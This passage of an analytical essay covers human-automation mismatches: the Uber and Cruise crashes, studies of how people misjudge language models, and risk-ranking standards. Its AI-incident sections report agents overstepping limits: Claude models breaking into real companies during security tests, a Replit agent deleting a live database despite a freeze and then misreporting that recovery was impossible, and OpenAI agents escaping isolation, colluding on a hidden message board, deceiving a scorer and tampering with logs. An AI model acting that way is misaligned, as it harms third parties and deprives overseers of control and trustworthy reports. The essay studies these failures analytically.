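The NTSB attributes her distraction to *automation complacency*, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Research suggests that people detect failures less well when failures are uncommon, so improving the machine can make human checking worse. In the invented example, if better software halves the frequency of mismatches to 0.05 but the supervisor now misses three in ten, the risk is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0015, which is higher than the original 0.001.

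Uber had also removed protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car videos of the operators. It had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. These factors were separate from any mismatch in understanding, as was the methamphetamine in the pedestrian's blood, which the NTSB thought might have impaired her judgment.

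Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to account for the possibility of pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also put a second person back in the car.

### The robotaxi in San Francisco

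The collision on 2 October 2023 involved a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The evidence is less independent than in the other cases. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the public account comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent did the technical part.

A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi and threw her in front of it. The taxi's software had correctly detected and tracked both the car and the pedestrian, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi slowed only slightly before hitting her. Its left wheel ran over her, and it stopped.

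The Cruise robotaxi then moved off again with the woman underneath. Its software had classified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to pull over after a side collision instead of stopping where it was. The software also had the car's position wrong. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors.

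This closely fits Leveson's account. Pulling over is a sensible way to clear the road after a minor side impact, but it was dangerous here because the software's model of the situation had the wrong kind of collision, the wrong lane and no pedestrian. According to IoT World Today, the investigators thought an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and checked before driving on.

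The taxi had no driver to do this. Cruise had a remote assistance team, but according to Fortune (2024), investigators could not establish exactly what the team saw that evening. By the time anyone there could have understood the situation, the car may already have been moving. The machine's side of this mismatch is therefore well documented, but the human side is largely a comparison with a hypothetical driver.

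The mismatch explains why the taxi dragged the woman for 20 feet, but that accounts for only part of her injuries. The human driver caused the first impact, and the taxi would have hit her even if its software had interpreted everything afterwards correctly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it alleged that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the accident. Improving the car's perception would not have prevented that failure between the company and the state.

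### Does a mismatch explain anything?

An investigator who knows how a flight ended can nearly always find some difference between what the pilots thought and what was true. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two researchers on accidents and human error, made a broader criticism of explanations based on such differences. They argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" often just rename the accident. For example, an investigator may say that a crew flew into a hill because they had lost awareness of their position, when the only evidence that they had lost it is that they hit the hill. An explanation of this kind fits any accident, so no evidence could count against it. Dekker has also stressed hindsight, since the awareness that a crew "lost" may consist of facts that became important only once everyone knew the outcome.

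The official reports on these crashes use both terms. KNKT defines situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next, and concludes that the missing sensor alert reduced the pilots' awareness. The NTSB calls the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. But the videos and phone records show only that she wasn't watching the road. She may have trusted the car too much, or she may have been bored and known she was taking a risk.

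The automation researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust as scientific concepts, arguing that researchers can measure them separately from performance. In one common method, the experimenter freezes a flight simulator, blanks the screens, asks the pilot about the state of the aircraft and compares the answers with its actual state. A pilot can understand the situation and still fly badly, or misunderstand it and fly well by luck, so measuring awareness is not the same as measuring performance. Separating the concepts is also useful in practice, because a pilot who has misunderstood the aircraft needs different help from one who is overloaded.

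The reply is more convincing about experiments than about accidents, because a real flight can't be paused to question the crew. A mismatch is a good explanation of an accident when there is evidence of it from before the harm and some reason to think that removing it would have changed the outcome. The software's side of the Tempe crash clearly meets both conditions. The car logged each classification as it happened, and the later simulation gives some support to the claim that better tracking would have prevented the collision. The evidence in the Lion Air case is also good. The captain asked for the airspeed procedure long before the crash, and the previous evening another crew had the same fault, stopped MCAS and survived. The evidence for Strasbourg is much weaker, since the investigators could not choose between mode confusion and a slip.

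Investigators can usually establish the computer's side of a mismatch much more firmly than the person's, because computers often record their representations and people do not.

### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

To judge how dangerous a type of mismatch is, a designer needs to know how often it leads to an accident. Investigators start from accidents and look for mismatches. However well they explain each accident, this can tell them only how often accidents involved a mismatch. To find the rate a designer needs, somebody also has to count the mismatches that did no harm.

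Suppose ten accidents occur in a million trips, and investigators find the same mismatch in six of the accidents. If that mismatch occurs on 100,000 of the trips, it leads to an accident 6 times in 100,000. If it occurs on only 1,000 trips, it leads to an accident 6 times in 1,000, a hundred times as often. The six accident reports would look the same in both cases.

Boeing's records of stick shaker warnings include many flights that a collection of fatal accidents would leave out. KNKT cites 27 reported cases between 2001 and 2018 in which the warning started during or soon after a 737's takeoff. Eighteen of the flights returned, three diverted and five continued to their destinations, including the Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash. The outcome of the remaining flight is unknown. Most of these pilots had to decide whether to believe a stall warning.

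Collections of AI incidents have the same limitation. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, which contains more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses. Hoffmann looks for a "chain of harm" that links a system's behaviour to the damage, and she identifies failures of human oversight as one of six ways in which harm occurs. The incidents are useful evidence that such failures happen and of how they unfold. But the database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories, and Hoffmann warns that its incidents may not be representative.

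Records of ordinary operation would be more informative. Uber's operators could use a tablet to record when the software behaved oddly or they had to take over, and its cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. A count of these events per thousand trips would include the mismatches that somebody noticed, but would miss any that went unnoticed because they had no visible effect, such as when the software misclassified a pedestrian who was waiting safely on the kerb.

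## Mismatches between people and current AI models and agents

Pilots learn about an aircraft from manuals and training, but people mostly learn what a language model can do by trying it on a few questions and guessing about the rest. If they guess wrong, they may give it work it does badly or check its answers too little. The model can also misinterpret its task, which matters more when it runs as an agent, because it can then do damage before anyone reads what it has written.

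### Guessing a model's abilities from one answer

Someone who sees a colleague solve a calculus problem can safely assume the colleague can also add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such assumptions about language models and whether the assumptions are right.

Participants in an online survey read a test question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 sets covering academic subjects, practical fields such as law, and reasoning puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so they trained a program to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates.

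People's revisions followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could learn from the survey. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after a right one. But a language model's abilities aren't related to each other in the way a person's are. Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out where one player ended up after the members of a football team swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question. People who had seen the right answer became more confident that Llama-2 would get the other question right.

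Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where x is a question, f is the model, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The remaining term, h(x | f), is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. It depends on f because people choose what to ask after seeing what the model can do. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance, so a model that gets right everything a weaker one does, and more, can never score lower. In use, it can.

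In one hypothetical example, a weaker model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user learns the weaker model's limits, gives it only arithmetic, and always gets right answers. After seeing the stronger model do multivariable calculus, he gives it all three kinds of problem. If he asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers are wrong. The stronger model gives him right answers that the weaker one couldn't, but also wrong answers that he has no reason to expect.

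Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. They varied the penalty for wrong answers, which corresponds to how sure a user would want to be before relying on a model. The table shows scores for three of the eight models, and higher is better.

| Model | Relies on it above 50% | Above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
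|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score for the least cautious user and the worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the gap for the most cautious user is tiny. For that user, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People would give GPT-4 a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on those questions, and nearly the same chance to Alpaca, a far weaker model. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with no margins of error given. The expectations are BERT's predictions, and the people surveyed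 were judging an unnamed model, so nobody observed users giving real work to GPT-4.

The study is much better evidence that people cannot tell where a model will fail than that stronger models make this worse. Other experiments suggest that people misjudge models because they assume the models are like them. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect a language model to struggle with the questions that people find hard. The paper also reports its own laboratory finding of "self-projection", in which people expect the model to make the same choices they would.

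People can also trust an AI system too little. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of risks in joint work between people and AI, describes users who reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume the student could recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why this assumption works for people and whether it works for language models. They argue that it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. If someone thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, all his haikus will be wrong in the same way, and a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

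Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, with f\* as the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on everything in S must be f\*. A language model may have an interpretation that no human would have, so it can agree with f\* throughout S and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages that were supposedly all façade. This failure of concept alignment is hard to notice when the model defines the concept well.

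Researchers tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed about 40 per cent of the time both when writing an example to meet certain conditions and when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then supplied a word that didn't rhyme.

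The models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time when deciding whether something was an example. Mancoridis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.55 for this task because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would represent guessing.

A further test matters more to anyone who has to work with such a model. The researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. With the doubling removed, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step, in less than 2 per cent. An operator could learn to work with a machine whose concept of a rhyme was odd but consistent, but could not form an accurate mental model of a concept that changes between requests.

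Consistency on that test did not guarantee consistency elsewhere. In an automated procedure, models wrote questions about a topic, answered them and then graded the answers. Their grades were wrong or contradicted their answers about 31 per cent of the time. In one case, a model worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, and then did not agree with its own answer.

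Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people for comparison. They judged only from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but students often memorise definitions and fail to apply them. Without a human error rate, the models' 40 per cent is hard to interpret. They do answer a related objection, that one definition is too easy a test. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding the concept, its performance on ten further questions improved only modestly.

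All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from the rates about the models people use in late 2026. A correct definition is still weak evidence of correct use until somebody has measured how often the two go together in the model being used.

### Confidence that readers cannot see

When a language model chooses among several answers, it assigns a probability to each. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) treat the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. Readers normally see only the text. In one illustration, the model's confidence in its answer was 0.46, while a reader of its explanation estimated a 0.95 chance that the answer was correct.

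The study had 301 participants in the United States. Each read the answers to 40 questions, with the model's explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

One measure in the study is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but readers of the standard explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached readers.

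Another measure, *calibration error*, compares confidence with accuracy. Suppose a reader gives each of 60 answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 60 per cent of them are. He gives each of another 40 a 50 per cent chance, and 50 per cent of them are right. His calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. Readers had much larger errors than the models did, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were too confident. Part of this overconfidence may come from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. The questions covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent right and PaLM 2 got 50 per cent. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This selection is less of a problem for the comparison of right answers with wrong ones.

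In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers trusted an answer more when its explanation sounded certain. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When participants rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39 per cent of the time. In those cases, checking by people who didn't know the subject made the answers less accurate.

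Steyvers and colleagues propose matching the wording of a model's answers to the model's confidence. They simulated this by keeping only the judgments where wording and confidence already matched, and readers' confidence then better reflected whether the answers were correct. No one in the study used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

The remedy also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and recent studies give reasons for caution. They tested models rather than their readers, so they don't repeat the experiment. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models were overconfident on average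 on one benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and the worst model by 59.6.

A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. On the narrow task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), five of six frontier models stated confidence that was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

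If a model is overconfident, wording that accurately conveys its confidence will make the reader's confidence match the model's, but both will be wrong, as with the washed-away bridge.

### Three breaches during tests at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the testers wanted, what they told the models and what the models wrote as they worked.

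The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The testers intended the exercises to stay inside a sealed environment. They told the models that it was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic ran the environment with another company, Irregular, and because of a misunderstanding between them, the machines could reach the internet without either company knowing.

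The testers and the models started with the same false picture of the environment but differed over scope. The testers meant only one fictional target, but the instructions permitted anything the model could reach. This difference would have had no effect in a sealed environment, much like the user's missing fourth mode in the two-button example. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems that were in and out of scope.

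The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke into it, in the end obtaining login credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

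Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and did not reconsider. Anthropic considers the lengths to which the model went less than ideal, regardless of whether it believed its environment was real.

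The third model, an unreleased one for internal research, could not reach its fictional target, so it searched for others and broke into a company's application. For most of the run, it treated real machines as part of the exercise. It stopped after it found evidence that the application was unconnected to the exercise and concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says that models that recognised a real system and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge. The detailed account only partly supports this explanation, since it reports that reasoning in two of Opus 4.7's four runs and doesn't explain the other two. Anthropic notes that the most recent model behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

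These statements are based on Anthropic's reading of its own models' transcripts. At the time of the disclosure, the company promised to release one transcript with light redactions and was discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's written reasoning is also weaker evidence than the log of Uber's test car, because a sentence in the reasoning may not have caused the model's next action.

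### A deleted database

The best-known case of an agent destroying a user's data is less well documented. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, reported on social media that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to freeze all changes. Lemkin said the agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

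Lemkin had told the agent the rule, but it may still have misread the state of the project. Replit did not then keep a user's test database separate from the live one, and an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will treat deletion as harmless. The agent's widely quoted explanation, that it had ignored instructions and panicked, is poor evidence because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whenever asked. Anthropic's transcripts are better evidence in one respect, because the reasoning in them came before the actions.

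Replit responded by separating the two kinds of database automatically, which protects users on either explanation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An OpenAI incident earlier in July 2026 was superficially similar. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got round controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an unreleased research model. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed, whereas Anthropic's models used a path that was already open.

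Early reports left open the possibility that the incident was a misunderstanding. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered what they did cheating, since they were looking for information that would help them pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's inquiry said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The fullest evidence came a month later in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

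According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part and, in its reasoning, described another agent's conduct as malicious.

The agents' task was to exploit weaknesses in software, where a barrier can be either a rule or part of the puzzle, so breaking out of the environment does not by itself show that they were disregarding a limit. Deceiving the scorer is stronger evidence, because it makes sense only if the agents' plans allowed for the scorer rejecting their solutions. This could still be described as a mismatch over the test of success, in which OpenAI wanted solutions and the agents pursued whatever the scorer would accept. Telling the agents that the scorer was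 supposed to reject cheats would not have removed that mismatch, because they were already acting on that information. OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

### Separating misunderstanding from disregard

The best way to tell misunderstanding from disregard is to look at what a system did once it had correct information. The systems in the five cases differed a good deal in what they did at that point.

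| System | Limit beforehand | Evidence on whether it recognised the limit | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research model | Simulation; no list of permitted targets | Concluded late in the run that the target was real | Stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Noted that the act would be wrong outside a simulation, then decided it was in one | Continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same | Recognised the target as real in all four runs | Continued |
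| Replit's agent | Freeze on changes | Only explanations given afterwards | Deleted the database |
| OpenAI's agents | Isolation from the internet and from one another | Tried to deceive the scorer and tamper with logs | Continued for days |

Anthropic's research model is the clearest case of misunderstanding, and OpenAI's agents are the clearest case of disregard. Mythos 5 falls between them because it acted on a false understanding of its situation but explained away evidence that could have corrected it. More evidence of the same kind might not have helped, but telling it plainly not to publish anything online might have. A misunderstanding of the scope could explain two of the Opus 4.7 runs, but the cause of the other two is unclear.

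A direct test would be to rerun the same model in the same situation, with the limits stated clearly, and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's disclosure does not report such a test, but the outside review the company was discussing would include access to run the models. If Opus 4.7 still attacked a target the prompt explicitly excluded, misunderstanding would no longer explain the behaviour, and a failure of intent alignment would be much more likely.

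Even a good account of what happened during an incident may not explain where the behaviour came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The investigation at OpenAI could not do this. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Yet CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's own inquiry had found that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach.

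People at OpenAI also had a mismatch with their agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### What the incidents show about frequency

Unlike collections of accident reports, Anthropic's review includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. It covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six involved the same exercise and the same company, so it is safer to count those four as one incident, making three in total. If the three were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about one in 230,000 runs to one in 16,000.

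The average also does not account for the conditions in which the incidents happened. A model could attack a real company only if its environment had an open path to the internet, and in at least two of the incidents it looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. The rate under those conditions is probably much higher than the average, but Anthropic does not say how many runs met them. The count also leaves out harmless cases of the same mistake.

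The figure of 700 agents at OpenAI calls for even more caution because the agents shared a message board and influenced one another. Their failures were not independent, and the proportion that joined one attack cannot be used to predict how often a single agent would start one.

Both companies were testing models without the protections that customers normally get. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar claim about detection. If they are right, the incidents are stronger evidence of the risk of testing than of the risk of ordinary use. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these claims in the published accounts.

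A developer that never searches its transcripts will have no incidents to report. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusion. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. Silence from other developers does not show that they have avoided the problem, either.

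The total also depends on what one counts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), part of a public monitor of AI incidents, combines everything in Anthropic's disclosure into one entry. The same events could be counted as three incidents, six runs or, if every machine that ran the malicious package is included, more than fifteen compromised systems. The entry attributes the events to a model malfunction caused by the misconfigured environment, so someone searching the monitor for misunderstood tasks could miss them.

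## How the severity of harm sets the urgency of closing a gap

Anyone who looks for gaps in a large system will probably find more than they can close at once, so it makes sense to start with the riskiest. But people who agree on every fact about two gaps can still disagree about which is riskier, because they define risk differently or have different values.

### Definitions of risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international committees follow when they write safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words. Neither text specifies how to combine the two, but engineers often multiply them. If scenario i has probability pᵢ and would cause damage dᵢ, its expected loss is pᵢ × dᵢ, and the total is the sum over all scenarios. TU Delft's online textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives expected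 loss as one measure alongside a more general definition.

The general definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They thought it misleading to call risk "probability times consequence", and defined it instead as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each scenario gives one triplet, and the risk is the whole set:

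R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N + 1

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage. The last scenario, number N + 1, stands for everything the analyst hasn't thought of. The analyst draws the risk as a curve, plotting the probability of at least a given amount of damage against that amount. If the frequencies themselves are uncertain, the analyst draws a family of curves at different levels of confidence.

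Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. They mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. An operator who has a gap is in much the same position, so their own sense of danger is a poor guide to how soon to close it.

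### Ranking two gaps

Suppose people use a system a million times a year, and it has two gaps. One wastes ten minutes in 2 per cent of uses, or about 3,333 hours a year. The other kills one person per 100,000 uses, or ten people a year. In this invented example, which gap ranks as more urgent depends heavily on the rule used to rank them.

| Ranking rule | Which gap comes first | Value judgement the rule needs |
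|---|---|---|
| Number of occurrences | Time-wasting gap, by 20,000 to 10 | Every occurrence matters equally |
| Worst outcome | Fatal gap | No amount of lost time outweighs a death |
| Expected loss | Fatal gap, if a death counts for more than 333 lost hours | Lives and time have an exchange rate, and small losses to many people add up |
| Loss avoided per dollar spent | Depends on the cost of each repair | As for expected loss, and a life-saving repair may wait if the money does more elsewhere |

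Counting occurrences is a bad rule here, but a company can easily follow it by accident if it ranks problems by the number of complaints. Ranking by expected loss sensibly puts the fatal gap first unless preventing a death is worth less than 333 hours, or about two weeks, of saved time. If an hour is worth $30 and preventing a death is worth $10 million, the time-wasting gap costs $100,000 a year and the fatal one $100 million.

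The choice between worst outcome and expected loss becomes difficult when the fatal gap is much rarer. At one death per 100 million uses, it would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, which at the same prices also comes to $100,000. The two gaps would then rank equally by expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick object to this, saying that a rare disaster and a common nuisance are "clearly not the same thing at all". But someone who always put the worst outcome first would keep spending on ever smaller chances of a death and never fix the nuisance, however many people it annoyed.

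Some safety policies put preventing deaths ahead of reducing lesser losses. Vanderhaegen and Carsten discuss Vision Zero, a road safety policy that aims for no road user to be killed or seriously injured. They also describe a method that divides losses into "costs", which are acceptable, and "deficits", which are not. Under that method, lost minutes could count as a cost and deaths as a deficit. This would avoid having to set a number of minutes equal to a death, though somebody would still have to decide which losses are acceptable.

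The cost of repair can reverse the ranking again. If a new $10,000 label would close the time-wasting gap and a $50 million redesign would close the original fatal one, in the first year the label would save $10 for each dollar spent and the redesign would save $2. This difference is a good reason to order the label at once, but not to delay the redesign unless the same people have to do both jobs.

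### What else makes a gap urgent

The urgency of closing a gap depends on how severe the harm is and on how fast it accumulates while the gap stays open, which depends on exposure. The fatal gap in the example causes about one death every five weeks, so finishing the redesign three months late would lead to two or three more deaths on average. If the developer found the same gap before releasing the system, it would be just as severe, but a late redesign would cause no deaths as long as the developer also delayed the release.

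The urgency also depends on whether anyone can still intervene. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe high-stakes systems as those where errors have severe consequences, there is much uncertainty or time pressure, and oversight has little chance of reversing an error. In their invented example, an AI system advises an air traffic controller on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. If the controller can't understand the advice in time, it is useless in that emergency. The controller may then start to ignore the system or, worse, follow its advice without understanding it. If the controller had twenty minutes to spare, the same confusing advice would only be irritating.

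Two gaps that look equally severe at first can differ in urgency because the harm from one is easier to reverse. A user whose agent deletes a database loses an afternoon if there is a good backup, but may lose the business if that was the only copy. Backups would not correct the agent's misunderstanding, but they would make correcting it much less urgent.

Finally, a cheap remedy makes a gap more urgent to close, even if the harm is small. Kaplan and Garrick argue that nobody can call a risk acceptable in isolation, because people accept a risk as part of an option that also has costs and benefits. A risk is therefore unacceptable if a small expense would reduce it. Any new gaps that a remedy creates count against it. For example, changing a cockpit display that thousands of pilots already know could confuse some of them for a while.

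Whether a system should stop and ask in a particular case also depends on the information it has at that moment.

### How standards turn severity into work

Safety standards have to give engineers something more definite than a list of considerations. Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, governs the design of American military systems. The current edition, Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amended version of it. The 2012 text has four grades of severity:

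- *Catastrophic*: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- *Critical*: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- *Marginal*: an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
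- *Negligible*: anything less.

The scale's highest grade starts at one death, so a crash that kills a pedestrian gets the same grade as one that kills everybody on an airliner. The time-wasting gap isn't on the scale because the standard's definition of monetary loss includes things such as repairs, clean-up and injuries, but not wasted time.

For most hazards, engineers use a table to combine severity with one of six probability levels, which gives a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The standard treats software differently because engineers can't estimate the failure probability of a single software function from historical data, as they can for a bolt or a pump. They instead grade how much control the software has. Severity and control together give a number from 1 to 5, with 1 requiring the most work.

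| What the software controls | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: controls hardware, with no safe way to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: leaves time for independent safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: informs decisions, but safety doesn't depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
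| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Software rated 1 needs an analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. A rating of 2 doesn't require the code analysis, a 3 doesn't require the design analysis either, and a 4 requires only safety-specific testing. If a contractor leaves the work for software rated 1 unfinished, the programme manager must either pay to finish it or prepare a formal acceptance of a high risk. This rule is sensible because it counts missing evidence against the system.

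If the cruise control accelerates on a wet road while the driver expects the car to coast, a crash could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. The cruise control is semi-autonomous if the driver has time to switch it off, and autonomous if he doesn't. Both rows give a 1, so the engineers can tell how much work to do without first settling how quickly drivers react.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability is how easily the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm. If none of the grades is zero, adding the three digits gives the required level. A total of 10 means level D (the strictest), 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

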